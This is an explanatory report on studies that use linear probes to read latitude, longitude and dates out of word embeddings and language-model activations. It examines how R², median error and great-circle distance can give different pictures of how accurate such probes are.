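# Effect sizes in claims that text representations recover geography, magnitudes and dates

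## What does it mean to read a map or a timeline out of a text model?

A text representation is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model trained on text assigns to a word, a name or a passage. The model learns these numbers from which words appear together, without being given a map, yet the vectors of cities carry information about where the cities are. Researchers have known this since at least 2009, when Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from word statistics. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) lists later studies that did something similar for population, national income and human ratings of size. The usual method is to fit a simple predictor on some items and score it on others. The score is an effect size, which measures how closely the predictions match the facts. People have drawn conclusions from it as large as the claim that language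 models contain a model of the world.

### From a name to a pair of coordinates

The Canary Islands lie at about 28 degrees north and 16 degrees west. To find out whether a text representation encodes this location, a researcher first needs a vector for the name, which can come from several sources.

The simplest source is a static word embedding, which gives each word one fixed vector learned from which words occur together in a large body of text. Common ones are GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, and the versions Barenholtz used have 300 numbers per word. A two-word name gets the average of two vectors. This approach is crude. For example, GloVe has a single entry for "canary", so the bird and the islands share a vector. An entity vector avoids this problem because it represents one identified person or place. Wikipedia2Vec, for instance, learns a vector for each Wikipedia article, partly from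 the words around links to that article.

A large language model computes new vectors for every text. It splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer gives every token a new vector, called an activation, that draws on the tokens before it. In Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, an activation has 4,096 numbers. Researchers generally use the activation at the last token of a name, because it is the first that can depend on the whole name.

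None of these vectors has an entry for latitude. So the researcher trains a probe, which is a simple predictor, usually linear, that reads a property from a representation. The true value of the property is the target. The standard probe for places is a ridge regression. It predicts latitude as a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and it picks the weights that make the squared errors on a set of training places small, with a penalty on large weights so that thousands of them cannot simply fit accidents of the sample. If the rows of A are the training activations and the rows of Y the true coordinates, the weights are

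W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researcher then takes the vector for the Canary Islands, which played no part in the fitting, multiplies it by W and sees how far the answer falls from 28 north, 16 west. For a timeline, the names are those of people and the target is the year of death.

The fitting uses the true coordinates of thousands of training places. The resulting map therefore depends on both those coordinates and the vectors, and much of the argument about such maps is over how much each contributes.

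### The standard case

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024), Gurnee and Tegmark ran this procedure on tens of thousands of names at a time, whereas earlier studies had covered a few hundred well-known cities. They built six datasets totaling 186,669 names and probed three sizes of Llama-2, a family of language models from 2023. Their headline score is R², roughly the share of the target's variation that the predictions account for. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

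| Dataset | Names | Target and span | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude and longitude, worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude and longitude, 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude and longitude within the city | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
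| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date, 1950 to 2020 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date, 2010 to 2020 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

These are scores on test names, for linear probes on activations 60% of the way up the stack of layers.

The names are mostly famous. For world places, the authors kept entries whose Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 page views from 2018 to 2020, as a rough proxy for whether a language model's training data would have included the name. For historical figures, they kept the 350 most famous people who died in each decade, judging fame by a person's number in the Wikidata database, which they admit is an imperfect measure. They warn that the world sample leans towards English-speaking countries. About a quarter of its names came with a state or province attached, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". The authors reworded these as "Iowa's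 Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of a state, but "Iowa" still appears earlier in the input.

The split between training and test names also matters. For New York, the authors kept all buildings of one complex, such as a university, on the same side of the split, and they did the same with all works by one artist or writer. They did not group world places or historical figures this way, so a test town in France usually has many other French towns in the training set. Barenholtz re-ran these two datasets on the original split and scored about 7,000 test names in each.

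Several findings besides the table support the authors' reading. R² rises through the first half of the layers and then levels off, so the information at the last token builds up as the model processes the name. Larger models do better on every dataset. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network changes little. For the largest model on world places, R² rises from 0.91 to 0.93, and for the smallest model on headlines it falls. Adding a question about latitude and longitude before the name makes almost no difference, but adding ten random tokens lowers the score noticeably.

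Nobody seriously disputes the numbers. Barenholtz got 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for historical figures with Llama-2-7B, and Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, got 0.218 for New York against a published 0.219. But these results describe models from 2023 and don't measure how well a model from late 2026 can place a town. Researchers still use the method on newer models. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, then probed each layer for signs of spatial order.

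### A world model, or its ingredients

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" softened its conclusion between versions. The abstract that circulated in October 2023 ended with the view that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". The later version, as Barenholtz quotes it, claims only the "basic ingredients of a world model". The weaker claim is sensible, because the experiments had not changed in any way that would show whether the models had learned a world model or only its ingredients.

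Both phrases go further than the probe does. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves write that a high score does not imply that the model uses the information the probe extracts. They tested for use separately, in single neurons. One neuron in Llama-2-7B has an activity that correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed its activity at different values while the model completed a sentence about when a famous work was written, the predicted decade changed. When they switched off a neuron sensitive to location, the model got worse at predicting, for example, the word "Europe" after a phrase describing Mount Etna as one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes. These results are evidence that the model uses some of this information. They fall well short of showing that it uses the whole weighted sum of 4,096 entries that makes up the probe's latitude, and Gurnee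 and Tegmark do not say that it does. They "conjecture, but do not show" a fuller causal world model.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, objected to the stronger wording, saying that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". He had little doubt about the results, but argued that a correlation between vectors and locations is no substitute for a map. He pointed to the paper's world map, which places a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. He added that the finding was old, and that it was unclear whether large language models did any better than earlier techniques.

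The floating cities are weaker evidence than they look, because they are the probe's output. When a vector doesn't determine whether a town is in New England or old England, a regression that minimises squared error will put the town somewhere in the ocean between them. The picture therefore shows that the readout is imprecise, which matters, but not what the model would answer if asked where the town is. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus had consulted, made a related complaint that the recovered longitude runs in a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees, with no sign that the two ends meet. But the researchers chose that target, and a linear probe trained on it can return nothing else, whatever the vectors contain.

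Davis's other point is much harder to answer. He thought it very unlikely that a model, when asked the distance between a city that the probe puts in the ocean and one that it places correctly, would give an answer that follows from their positions on the probe's map. If he is right, the model is using other information to answer. Nothing in the table tests this, and even a perfect R² could not.

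Ruder, in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, took much the same view of the study's novelty as Marcus, in a friendlier tone. He found the result unsurprising given what word embeddings and small networks could already do with place names, and said the study needed those older methods as baselines. Gurnee and Tegmark had dismissed the earlier work as covering few cities and finding "fairly weak correlations". That argument is about effect sizes, and settling it requires running the old and new representations on the same names, as Barenholtz later did. Marcus was still separating language models from world models at the end of 2025, in Marketplace's *large language models versus world models*.

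### Three questions in one score

Much of this dispute conflates three questions: whether the information is present in the representation at all, how much is there and how precise it is, and what kind of structure carries it.

Even a very weak correlation can show that a model's representations contain some information about location. With 7,000 independent test items, a correlation of about 0.02 between predictions and truth is enough to rule out zero at the usual 5% level (own calculation, 1.96 divided by the square root of 7,000). Neighbouring towns are not independent, so the true threshold is somewhat higher. Every score in the table, including New York's, is well above it, as Marcus grants.

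An effect size measures how much of a map a readout recovers and how precisely, but the number can be hard to interpret. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on planetary orbits instead of text. Linear readouts of its position vectors reach an R² of about 0.86 on both axes, close to the Llama-2-7B score for world places. On the recovered map, a circular orbit becomes a fuzzy cloud. Points land in roughly the right quadrant, but their arrangement within it is badly scrambled. Whether 0.86 is good depends on whether one needs only the right quadrant or the shape of the orbit. It also depends on how well simple inputs would predict the target without the model, which is why Garg argues that a raw probe score has no fixed meaning.

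People who talk about a "world model" care about the third question, and a single score does not answer it. Gurnee and Tegmark raise the clearest objection to their own result. Suppose the model has only one feature for each country, on for places in that country and off for all others. A probe could then give each feature a weight equal to its country's latitude, and every town would land at the centre of its country. The map would look reasonable and R² would be high, but all the geography would come from the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving whole countries and periods out of the probe's training data, and took the results as weak evidence that the model represents more than country labels.

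Gurnee and Tegmark guess at an intermediate structure, a mesh of reference points at several scales, with each place represented as a blend of the nearest ones. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) finds many location features in Llama-2-7B that respond to single US states, and time features that separate one decade from the next. These look more like a collection of local features than a single continuous scale. Even a smooth map may reflect only word association. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved that, under idealised conditions, word embeddings take on a regular, wave-like geometry if the rate at which words occur together depends only on the distance between the things they name. Linear probes can read coordinates from this geometry.

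All of these arrangements could produce the same R². Telling them apart requires comparing the result with that of the same probe on static word embeddings, on the spelling of the names, on country labels alone, or on regions left out of the training set. Barenholtz argues that, in general, decodability alone cannot distinguish a representation of a property from fixed associations between words. Even if every such comparison clearly favored the model's representations, Davis's question would remain open. Harding, writing on what representation should mean in language processing, lists three separate criteria: carrying information, using it, and being able to misrepresent. A probe score is evidence only for the first.

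### Four kinds of score

Studies report their effect sizes on four main kinds of scale. R² and related scores measure how much of the variation in the target the predictions capture. Rank correlations measure only whether the predictions come in the right order. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this kind for ordering State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 by date. Representational similarity analysis, along with methods that fit one map onto another, tests whether items that are far apart in the world are also far apart in the representation. Distance errors give the number of kilometres or years by which a prediction misses. Because a miss of 500 km means far more on the American East Coast than in Siberia, Gurnee and Tegmark add a proximity error, which is the share of entities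 predicted to be closer to the true location than the target entity's own prediction, with 0.5 as chance.

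## How large are the errors behind an R² of 0.9?

R² compares two sets of errors on the same test items: the probe's, and those of someone who ignores the vectors and guesses the average for every name. If y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values, then

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

Dividing both sums by the number of items turns the lower one into the variance of the target, which is the square of its standard deviation (SD), and the upper one into the mean squared error. Rearranging gives

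typical error = SD of the target × √(1 − R²),

where "typical error" means the root mean squared error, in years, degrees or kilometres. Because of the square root, R² gets close to 1 long before the errors get close to 0.

| R² | Typical error, as a share of the target's SD | In years, if the SD is 482 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 482 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 341 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 241 |
| 0.9 | 32% | 152 |
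| 0.99 | 10% | 48 |

The last column was calculated for this report from the SD that Barenholtz gives for the years of death of historical figures who have an entity vector. A probe with an R² of 0.9 on those people would typically be off by about 150 years. It would put two people who died 150 years apart in the right order about three times in four (own calculation, assuming independent, normally distributed errors). Halving its error would require an R² of 0.975.

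Root-mean-square error gives large misses extra weight, so it can be well above the median error. For Llama-2-7B, it is about 204 years on these figures, while half the predictions are within 84 years of the correct date.

Because the typical error is proportional to the square root of 1 − R², a larger gain in R² can also mean a smaller percentage reduction in error. Gurnee and Tegmark report that their largest model has its greatest advantage over the others on the New York City dataset, and suggest that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-70B, R² rises by 0.14 for New York and by only 0.03 for world places. But the typical error falls by about 9% for New York, the smallest reduction on any of the six datasets, compared with 14% for world places and between 12% and 26% for the other four (own calculation, treating the average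 R² over latitude and longitude as a single score).

### Why R² is not the squared correlation

Many people read R² as the square of Pearson's correlation r between predictions and truth. For an ordinary least-squares regression scored on its own training data, the two are equal. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, explains why this breaks down on new items. Least squares forces the fitted values to be uncorrelated with the remaining errors on the training data, and nothing forces this anywhere else. Expanding the squares in the definition shows what comes between them:

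R² = r² − (offset / SD)² − (spread ratio − r)².

The offset is the average prediction minus the average true value. The spread ratio is the SD of the predictions divided by the SD of the true values. The two terms subtracted from r² are squares, so R² can never exceed r².

Suppose a probe predicts every year of death exactly 482 years too late, and 482 years is also the standard deviation of the true years. The correlation is a perfect 1, but R² is 0. If the predictions are 964 years too late, the correlation is still 1 and R² is −3. A constant offset doesn't affect correlation, nor does stretching or shrinking the scale, but both count as errors in R².

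The second deduction vanishes when the spread ratio equals r rather than 1, so a probe minimises squared error by pulling its predictions towards the average. An R² of 0.22 for New York corresponds to an r of about 0.47, so a well-tuned probe's map of the city would be a bit under half the true width (own calculation). This shrinkage partly explains why towns end up in the ocean on the world map.

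In the standard setup, the difference between R² and r² hardly matters. Tipton shows that for ridge regression with the best penalty, the expected gap is at most 1/(2n) whenever the probe predicts at least as well as guessing the average, where n is the number of items. This is negligible with thousands of names. The derivation assumes independent items with equally noisy targets. Neighbouring towns don't meet these assumptions, but a random split should still keep the gap small. The gap can be large for overfitted least squares. When its predictions are only as good as guessing the average, R² is 0, but r² is still about half the share of variance that the predictors actually explain. In Tipton's simulations, R² fell as low as −29 when there were nearly as many predictors as observations.

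The two scores also diverge when the test items differ systematically from the training items. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one type of work, such as films or books, when training release-date probes, then tested the probes on that type. For Llama-2-70B the proximity error rose from 0.159 to 0.271, but the rank correlation stayed high. They suspected an offset, since the types are spread differently over the years. A constant offset makes the predicted dates wrong without changing the order of the works, so whether it should lower a score depends on whether one wants to know the dates or only the order.

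When they restricted the probe to the few directions in which activations vary most and then added more, rank correlation rose much faster than R². They take the gap as evidence that the model represents space and time explicitly, and that the probe needs the extra directions to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees and dates. But some of the gap is arithmetic. R² is on a squared scale, so a well-tuned probe whose predictions correlate with the truth at 0.7 has an R² of about 0.5. The R² curve would therefore lie below the correlation curve even if no conversion were needed, and it is fairer to compare R² with the square of the correlation.

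### What a negative score means

Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, define R² on new data by comparing the model's squared error with the squared error from simply predicting the average. When positive, the score is the share of the average's squared error that the model removes. It can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit and is negative when the model predicts worse than the average.

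When Barenholtz held out each continent in turn, the Llama-2-7B probe had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude on the unseen continents. By the formula above, its typical errors were 10% and 28% larger than the SD of the places' true coordinates (own calculation).

The score here depends on which average the probe is compared with. Hawinkel and colleagues use the average of the training data, the only one a predictor could know, while the standard software function, scikit-learn's *r2_score*, uses the average of the test values. The two are practically the same on a random split of thousands of names, but they differ when a whole continent is missing from the training data, because the average of the remaining continents lies further from the missing one than the world average does. Always guessing the training average would then give an *r2_score* below zero. A negative score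 still shows that the probe failed to place the continent, but not that it did worse than a guess made without the vectors.

### One number for latitude and longitude

Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for places are plain averages of two R² values, one for latitude and one for longitude, which is also scikit-learn's default. Each R² divides the squared error by that coordinate's own variance, so the average does not account for places being spread much further east to west than north to south.

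Barenholtz reports latitude and longitude separately. On random splits of the world places, GloVe vectors score higher for longitude (0.55) than for latitude (0.48), even though the median error is 34 degrees for longitude and 12 for latitude. Llama-2-7B scores 0.89 on both, with median errors of 3 degrees for latitude and 8 for longitude. A degree of longitude also covers less ground away from the equator, about 111 km in Kenya and half that in southern Finland, but a ten-degree error counts the same towards R² in both places.

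Averaging R² over latitude and longitude can also hide a failure on one of them. With continents held out, the Wikipedia entity vectors average about −0.36. Their latitude score is −0.03, almost as good as always predicting the mean, but their longitude score is −0.68, which is much worse.

### The same errors on a narrower sample

The SD in the formula depends on which names are in the sample, so a different set of names can change R² a great deal even if the prediction errors stay the same size.

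R² depends on the range of the data as well as the size of the errors. In an example from *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained*, a statistics tutorial, age accounts for much of the variation in reading ability among children aged 5, 10 and 15, but very little among children aged 10, 10.2 and 10.4. Arnold's (2016) lecture slides, *R-squared*, compare a regression on the full range of a dataset with one on a narrower slice. The error variance is slightly lower on the slice, 0.29 rather than 0.30, but R² drops from 0.91 to 0.75.

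The historical figures show a similar pattern. Only 63% of them have an entity vector, and in Barenholtz's comparison these seem easier to date than the rest for every representation tested. Llama-2-7B, for example, scores 0.82 on figures with an entity vector and 0.68 on those without. Barenholtz notes that part of the difference is "mechanical", because the years of death have an SD of 482 years in the first group and 396 in the second, but does not calculate how large that part is. Converting the scores into typical errors gives its size.

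| Representation | R², with entity vector | R², without | Typical error, with (years) | Typical error, without (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.53 | 0.40 | 330 | 307 |
| fastText | 0.61 | 0.47 | 301 | 288 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.73 | 0.60 | 250 | 250 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 204 | 224 |

The errors are this report's calculations from the published scores and SDs, and assume that the SDs hold for the test figures. Llama-2-7B's error is about 20 years larger for people without an entity vector. Had it stayed at 204 years, R² would still have fallen from 0.82 to 0.73, because the dates in that group are less spread out. The actual R² was 0.68, so the narrower spread accounts for more than half of the drop, or roughly 56% to 68% allowing for rounding in the published scores. For Pythia-2.8B, an older and smaller language model, it accounts for the entire drop of 0.13. GloVe and fastText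 have slightly smaller errors in years on the group where their R² is lower. Barenholtz writes that items without an entity vector are harder for every representation, but for historical figures, measured in years, that holds only for Llama-2-7B.

The contrast between New York and the world is far more extreme. Gurnee and Tegmark don't give the spread of their New York places in kilometres, but the city measures about 47 km from north to south. Places spread evenly over that distance would have an SD of about 14 km, and the actual places are probably more clustered. At Llama-2-7B's R² of 0.22, the typical north–south error is then about 12 km at most (own calculation, applying the averaged score to latitude). Worldwide, the same model has an R² of 0.88, but half of its predictions are off by more than 758 km even among the better-covered places. A typical error of 12 km would give an R² above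 0.9999 worldwide if the places' latitudes had an SD of 20 degrees, while a typical error of 500 km would give an R² below −1,000 within New York.

Always guessing the middle of New York for buildings in the city also gives errors of around 14 km or less, so the New York probe's small error in kilometres does not make it the better probe. Its R² is low because it improves little on that guess. The error in kilometres measures something different, the distance between the predicted and true locations.

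The R² of 0.84 therefore depends on both the choice of names and Llama-2-70B. Had Gurnee and Tegmark sampled historical figures in proportion to the number of notable people from each period, instead of capping the number from each decade, recent deaths would probably dominate and the SD would be smaller. The same errors in years would then give a lower R². King, a political scientist, mockingly advised anyone who only wants a large R² to add or delete observations until the variance grows. There is no sign that Gurnee and Tegmark chose their sample for this reason, and covering every period evenly is a sensible way to test a timeline.

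### What the critics of R² objected to

Political scientists argued about this at length in the 1970s and 1980s. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, describes two plots that Christopher Achen published in 1977. The points scatter around the regression line equally in both, but the predictor varies more in the second, and R² is 0.2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. For a straight line with slope b,

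R² = b² Var(x) / (b² Var(x) + noise variance),

so quadrupling the variance of x is enough to get from one to the other (own calculation). *Fun with R²*, a collection of quotations for a Harvard statistics class, includes one that describes R² as a "Mulligan Stew" of causal strength, fit and the variance of the predictor.

By 1982 Achen had concluded that R² "measures nothing of serious importance" and wanted researchers to report the standard error of the regression instead. Lewis-Beck and Skalaban (1991), in *The R-Squared*, quote this along with Hanushek and Jackson's milder warning to use extreme caution when comparing R² between models estimated on different data sets. King argued that R² estimates nothing, because no quantity in the wider population corresponds to it, and that each value describes only the sample it came from.

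Only part of this applies to probes. These writers used regression to learn how strongly one thing affects another, which the slope measures directly and R² doesn't. A latitude probe is used for its predictions rather than to interpret its 4,096 weights, so it is reasonable to want a score for those predictions. The objection about spread still applies, and so does Achen's remedy of reporting the standard error of the regression, which is essentially the typical error in the tables above.

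Hawinkel and colleagues define a population counterpart of R², so King's claim that none exists is too strong. Its value depends on the prediction method, the number of training items, and how the target and the predictors vary together in the population. This definition only partly defends R², because a population with a different spread has a different true R². Historical figures with an entity vector and those without one, for example, are populations with different spreads.

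Hawinkel and colleagues also make the case for R². A mean squared error is hard to interpret because it depends on the unit of measurement and on how much the target varies. R² has no unit, so researchers can use it to compare how well they predict different things, such as several traits of a crop from the activity of its genes. This is useful because it is hard to say whether an error of 200 years for emperors is better or worse than one of 800 km for towns. But dividing by the variance, which removes the unit, also makes R² depend on the sample.

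King himself allowed R² one direct use, comparing different sets of predictors for the same dependent variable, and in *'Truth' Is Stranger Than Prediction, More Questionable Than Causal Inference* (King, 1991) he accepted that Robert Luskin had found ways to get some useful information out of it. Much of the research on probes compares predictors in this way. When Barenholtz scores GloVe and Llama-2-7B on the same 7,316 historical figures, the variance is the same for both, so the model with the higher R² always has the smaller typical error. The same is true when comparing layers or model sizes on one test set. It isn't true when comparing a New York dataset with a world dataset, or last year's list of cities with this year's, because the variance can differ.

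An important difference can also produce a low R². *This well-known paradox of R-squared is still buggin me (2024)*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, gives the example of voters in two kinds of state, where the Republican share is 45% or 55%. Knowing a voter's state gives an R² of just 1% for that person's vote, although ten points is a landslide in an election. According to the post, people usually care about the totals, so the variance between individual voters is the wrong basis for comparison. Similarly, a probe with a low R² for individual towns can still give a good estimate of where a country's towns lie on average, because the individual errors can largely cancel, provided they don't all point the same way.

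## What do errors in kilometres and years show that R² hides?

The two R² values for a set of places, one for latitude and one for longitude, don't tell anyone how far off the predictions are on the ground. For that, researchers measure the great-circle distance, the shortest path over the Earth's surface between the predicted point and the true one. With latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and longitudes λ₁ and λ₂, and treating the Earth as a sphere with a radius of 6,371 km, the distance is

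d = 2 × 6,371 km × arcsin √( sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2) ).

A probe that places the Canary Islands ten degrees too far north is off by about 1,110 km, and one that places them ten degrees too far east is off by about 980 km. The largest possible error is about 20,000 km.

### Where the map is cut

Gurnee and Tegmark train their probes on the straight longitude scale that Davis criticised, and so does Barenholtz. This scale causes errors in the Pacific, where it jumps from 180 to −180. Fiji, at about 178 degrees east, and Samoa, at about 172 degrees west, are about ten degrees apart, but the probe's targets for them are 178 and −172. A linear probe gives similar outputs for similar vectors, so if the vectors for Fiji and Samoa resemble each other, it can't get both right. A prediction halfway between the two targets would be at 3 degrees east, in the South Atlantic.

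Scoring in degrees adds to the problem. If a place on the equator lies at 179 degrees east and the probe predicts 179 degrees west, the error is 222 km, but R² counts it as 358 degrees. A longitude error of 90 degrees is 10,000 km at the equator but less than 800 km at 85 degrees north. In one of Barenholtz's tests on an unseen continent, the median longitude error was 181 degrees, although two points on a globe can be at most 180 degrees of longitude apart. The great-circle formula handles all these cases correctly, but it corrects only the scoring, and the probe has still been trained on longitudes that jump from 180 to −180 degrees.

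A linear probe could predict a point on the unit sphere, (cos φ cos λ, cos φ sin λ, sin φ), just as easily as latitude φ and longitude λ. The point is a better target because it has no cut at 180 degrees and no trouble at the poles. *CartoVec* (2026), a method for turning coordinates into vectors, starts with this conversion. In *X Marks the Spot*, Wei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) do something similar to work out where a photograph was taken. Their decoder outputs three numbers, scales them onto the sphere and learns by reducing the error in kilometres. Most places lie far from the date line and the poles, so the change would probably do little for a worldwide median, but it would matter for Fiji, which lies across the 180th meridian.

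A result from Feuerstein and colleagues counts against a break at 180 degrees longitude in the representations themselves. They ordered well-known places along three stretches of longitude by projecting the places' vectors onto an axis defined by a few seed places. They measured agreement with the true order using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares pairs of items. It was 0.85 from Tokyo east across the Pacific to Manhattan, 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest and 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo. They suggest that the model may represent longitude as a circle. But an axis that only separates Asian names from American ones would also do well on the Pacific stretch, and good order on separate stretches doesn't show that they join into a circle.

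### A few wrong continents

Researchers usually summarise distance errors by their mean, median or root mean square, which can differ widely. Suppose a probe misplaces 95 out of 100 towns by 200 km each and puts the other five on the wrong continent, 10,000 km away. Its median error is 200 km, its mean error is 690 km and its root mean squared error is about 2,240 km. If the 200 km errors shrink to 100 km, the median halves and the mean falls to 595 km, but the root mean squared error falls by only 6 km. If the 10,000 km errors shrink to 5,000 km instead, the root mean squared error roughly halves and the median stays the same (own calculation).

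R² also depends on squared errors, so a large improvement in the 95 ordinary predictions would hardly change it. For this reason, *ALIGN* (2025), which describes a system for locating traffic accidents, reports all three averages, and Wei and colleagues report both a mean and a median. They note that the few predictions on the wrong continent dominate the mean, while the median reflects the typical error.

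Their photographs also show that reducing large errors can leave fewer predictions close to the truth. When the system averages 16 guesses for each photograph, its mean error on a worldwide set of street-level images falls from 851 to 767 km, but the share of predictions in the right country also falls, from 83.4% to 82.6%. On another set, the share within 25 km of the truth falls from 47.5% to 41.5%. This can happen because the average of some guesses in Canada and others in Siberia is in neither place. An older comparison on the street-level images shows the effect more clearly. Plain regression had a lower mean error than a classifier that picks a cell on a map (1,481 km against 2,308 km), but it got the city right 0.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the classifier.

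The probes that place towns in the Atlantic are also averaging over possible locations, so another readout could probably get lower median errors from the same vectors.

### Equal R², half the distance

R² and distance disagree most clearly in Barenholtz's comparison of fixed vectors with transformers. All the representations in the table below were tested on the same 5,984 places, each of which has an entity vector. The split between training and test places is random. The last two columns, calculated for this report, give each representation's error as a percentage of GloVe's. The first uses the error implied by R² (averaging latitude and longitude), and the second uses the median distance.

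| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | Error relative to GloVe, from R² | Error relative to GloVe, from median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 100% | 100% |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 90% | 87% |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 87% | 83% |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 66% | 70% |
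| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 66% | 34% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 47% | 22% |

The two percentages stay within four points of each other for the fixed vectors but differ by more for the transformers. Pythia-2.8B and the entity vectors have the same average R², yet Pythia's median error is 1,192 km, less than half the entity vectors' 2,448 km. The smaller error is a little more than the distance from Paris to Rome, and the larger is about the distance from Paris to Moscow.

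Barenholtz's abstract describes the entity vectors as "matching Pythia-2.8B on coordinates". They match it in R², where the difference is 0.00 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.05), but not in kilometres. Barenholtz does say that Llama-2-7B's remaining advantage on places is mostly precision. Pythia has much of the same advantage, which the summary in R² leaves out. Here R² understates a language model's advantage, contrary to the worry that it makes language models look too good.

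The two sets of predictions probably have equal squared errors but very different median errors because they go wrong in different ways. An entity vector already belongs to a specific place, while a transformer has to infer from the name which place is meant. Pythia may locate most places fairly well but make large errors when it mistakes one place for another or has learned little about the name, whereas the entity vectors give an imprecise position for nearly every place. The mean errors, or a plot of all the errors, would test this.

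A modest number of large errors can make R² a poor guide to the typical error. Suppose 85% of a probe's latitude errors have a standard deviation 0.2 times that of the true latitudes. The other 15% come from confusing one place with another, and their standard deviation is 1.1 times that of the true latitudes, slightly worse than guessing the average. This probe has an R² of 0.78. A probe with the same R² whose errors all follow one normal distribution has a median error twice as large (own calculation).

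So Pythia's map is better for the typical place but probably worse for the places where its errors are largest. The median error describes the map no more completely than R² does, since it would stay at 1,192 km even if every prediction in the worse half landed on the far side of the planet.

### Errors in years

For dates, R² and the median error disagree less, and less regularly. On all 7,316 test figures with a GloVe vector, the median error is 175 years for GloVe (R² 0.50), 133 for Pythia (0.70) and 95 for Llama-2-7B (0.78). From GloVe to Pythia, the rise in R² implies a 23% reduction in error, and the median error falls by 24%. From GloVe to Llama, the implied reduction is 34%, but the median error falls by 46% (own calculation).

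Barenholtz also reports that entity vectors match Llama-2-7B on year of death. On the 4,707 test figures with an entity vector, R² is 0.80 for the entity vectors and 0.82 for Llama, a difference well within the margin of error. But Llama's median error is 84 years, 23% smaller than the entity vectors' 109 years, whereas the R² values imply an error only about 5% smaller. Pythia does worse than the entity vectors on both R² and median error (124 years), so the pattern for places does not hold for transformers in general.

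Reporting errors in years also makes it easier to judge whether a result is good. Llama's predictions have an R² of 0.82, but half of them miss by more than 84 years. An 84-year error would put Abraham Lincoln's death in 1781 or 1949, which is far off for a modern figure, though the same error would be respectable for a king of the ninth century BC.

### How text geolocation settled on 161 km

Researchers who predict where a text's author lives have argued about these averages for longer, mostly in work on Twitter users. *A Practical Guide for the Effective Evaluation of Twitter User Geolocation* (Mourad, Scholer and colleagues, 2019) traces the habit of reporting median and mean distance to Eisenstein and colleagues (2010). They also counted how often a prediction fell in the right US state or region, which was easier to interpret than a distance. In the same year, *You Are Where You Tweet*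 (Cheng, Caverlee and Lee) introduced accuracy within a given number of miles. It tested limits from 0 to 4,000 miles and placed 51% of users within 100 miles of home.

Later researchers kept the 100-mile (161 km) threshold. In *A Survey of Location Prediction on Twitter*, Zheng, Han and Sun (2017) found that it had become the usual choice and that very few studies used mean squared error, the quantity behind R². Mourad and colleagues call the limit "(perhaps) arbitrarily chosen". The original test covered only the United States. In a worldwide list of cities, the average distance from a city to its neighbours is 32 to 46 miles, so a prediction two cities away can still count as correct.

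Median error became popular because it is robust to outliers, but Mourad and colleagues found that it can hide too much of the error. In a 2016 competition, the best entry from the team CSIRO had a median error of 21 km and an entry from FujiXerox had 20 km, but their mean errors were 1,928 km and 963 km. CSIRO's errors were much more spread out between the median and the 75th percentile. That range contains a quarter of all predictions, too many to dismiss as outliers. FujiXerox put 88% of users in the right country and CSIRO 80%, but CSIRO put more in the right city, 53% to 46%. Mourad and colleagues recommend reporting several measures, which seems right for probes as well.

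*Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026) still uses the 161 km threshold, reporting accuracy within that distance alongside the mean error distance and the average logarithm of the errors. On the logarithmic measure, reducing an error from 1,000 to 100 km counts as much as reducing it from 100 to 10 km. The paper abbreviates mean error distance to "MED", which readers could easily mistake for the median.

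The probe on Llama-2-7B has a median error of 758 km, so it would fail the 161 km test for more than half the places. The comparison is somewhat unfair because many Twitter systems choose from a list of cities and can hit the target exactly, while a linear probe has to produce coordinates from a weighted sum. Still, a probe can have an R² of about 0.9 and be far less accurate than geolocation researchers would require to count a place as found.

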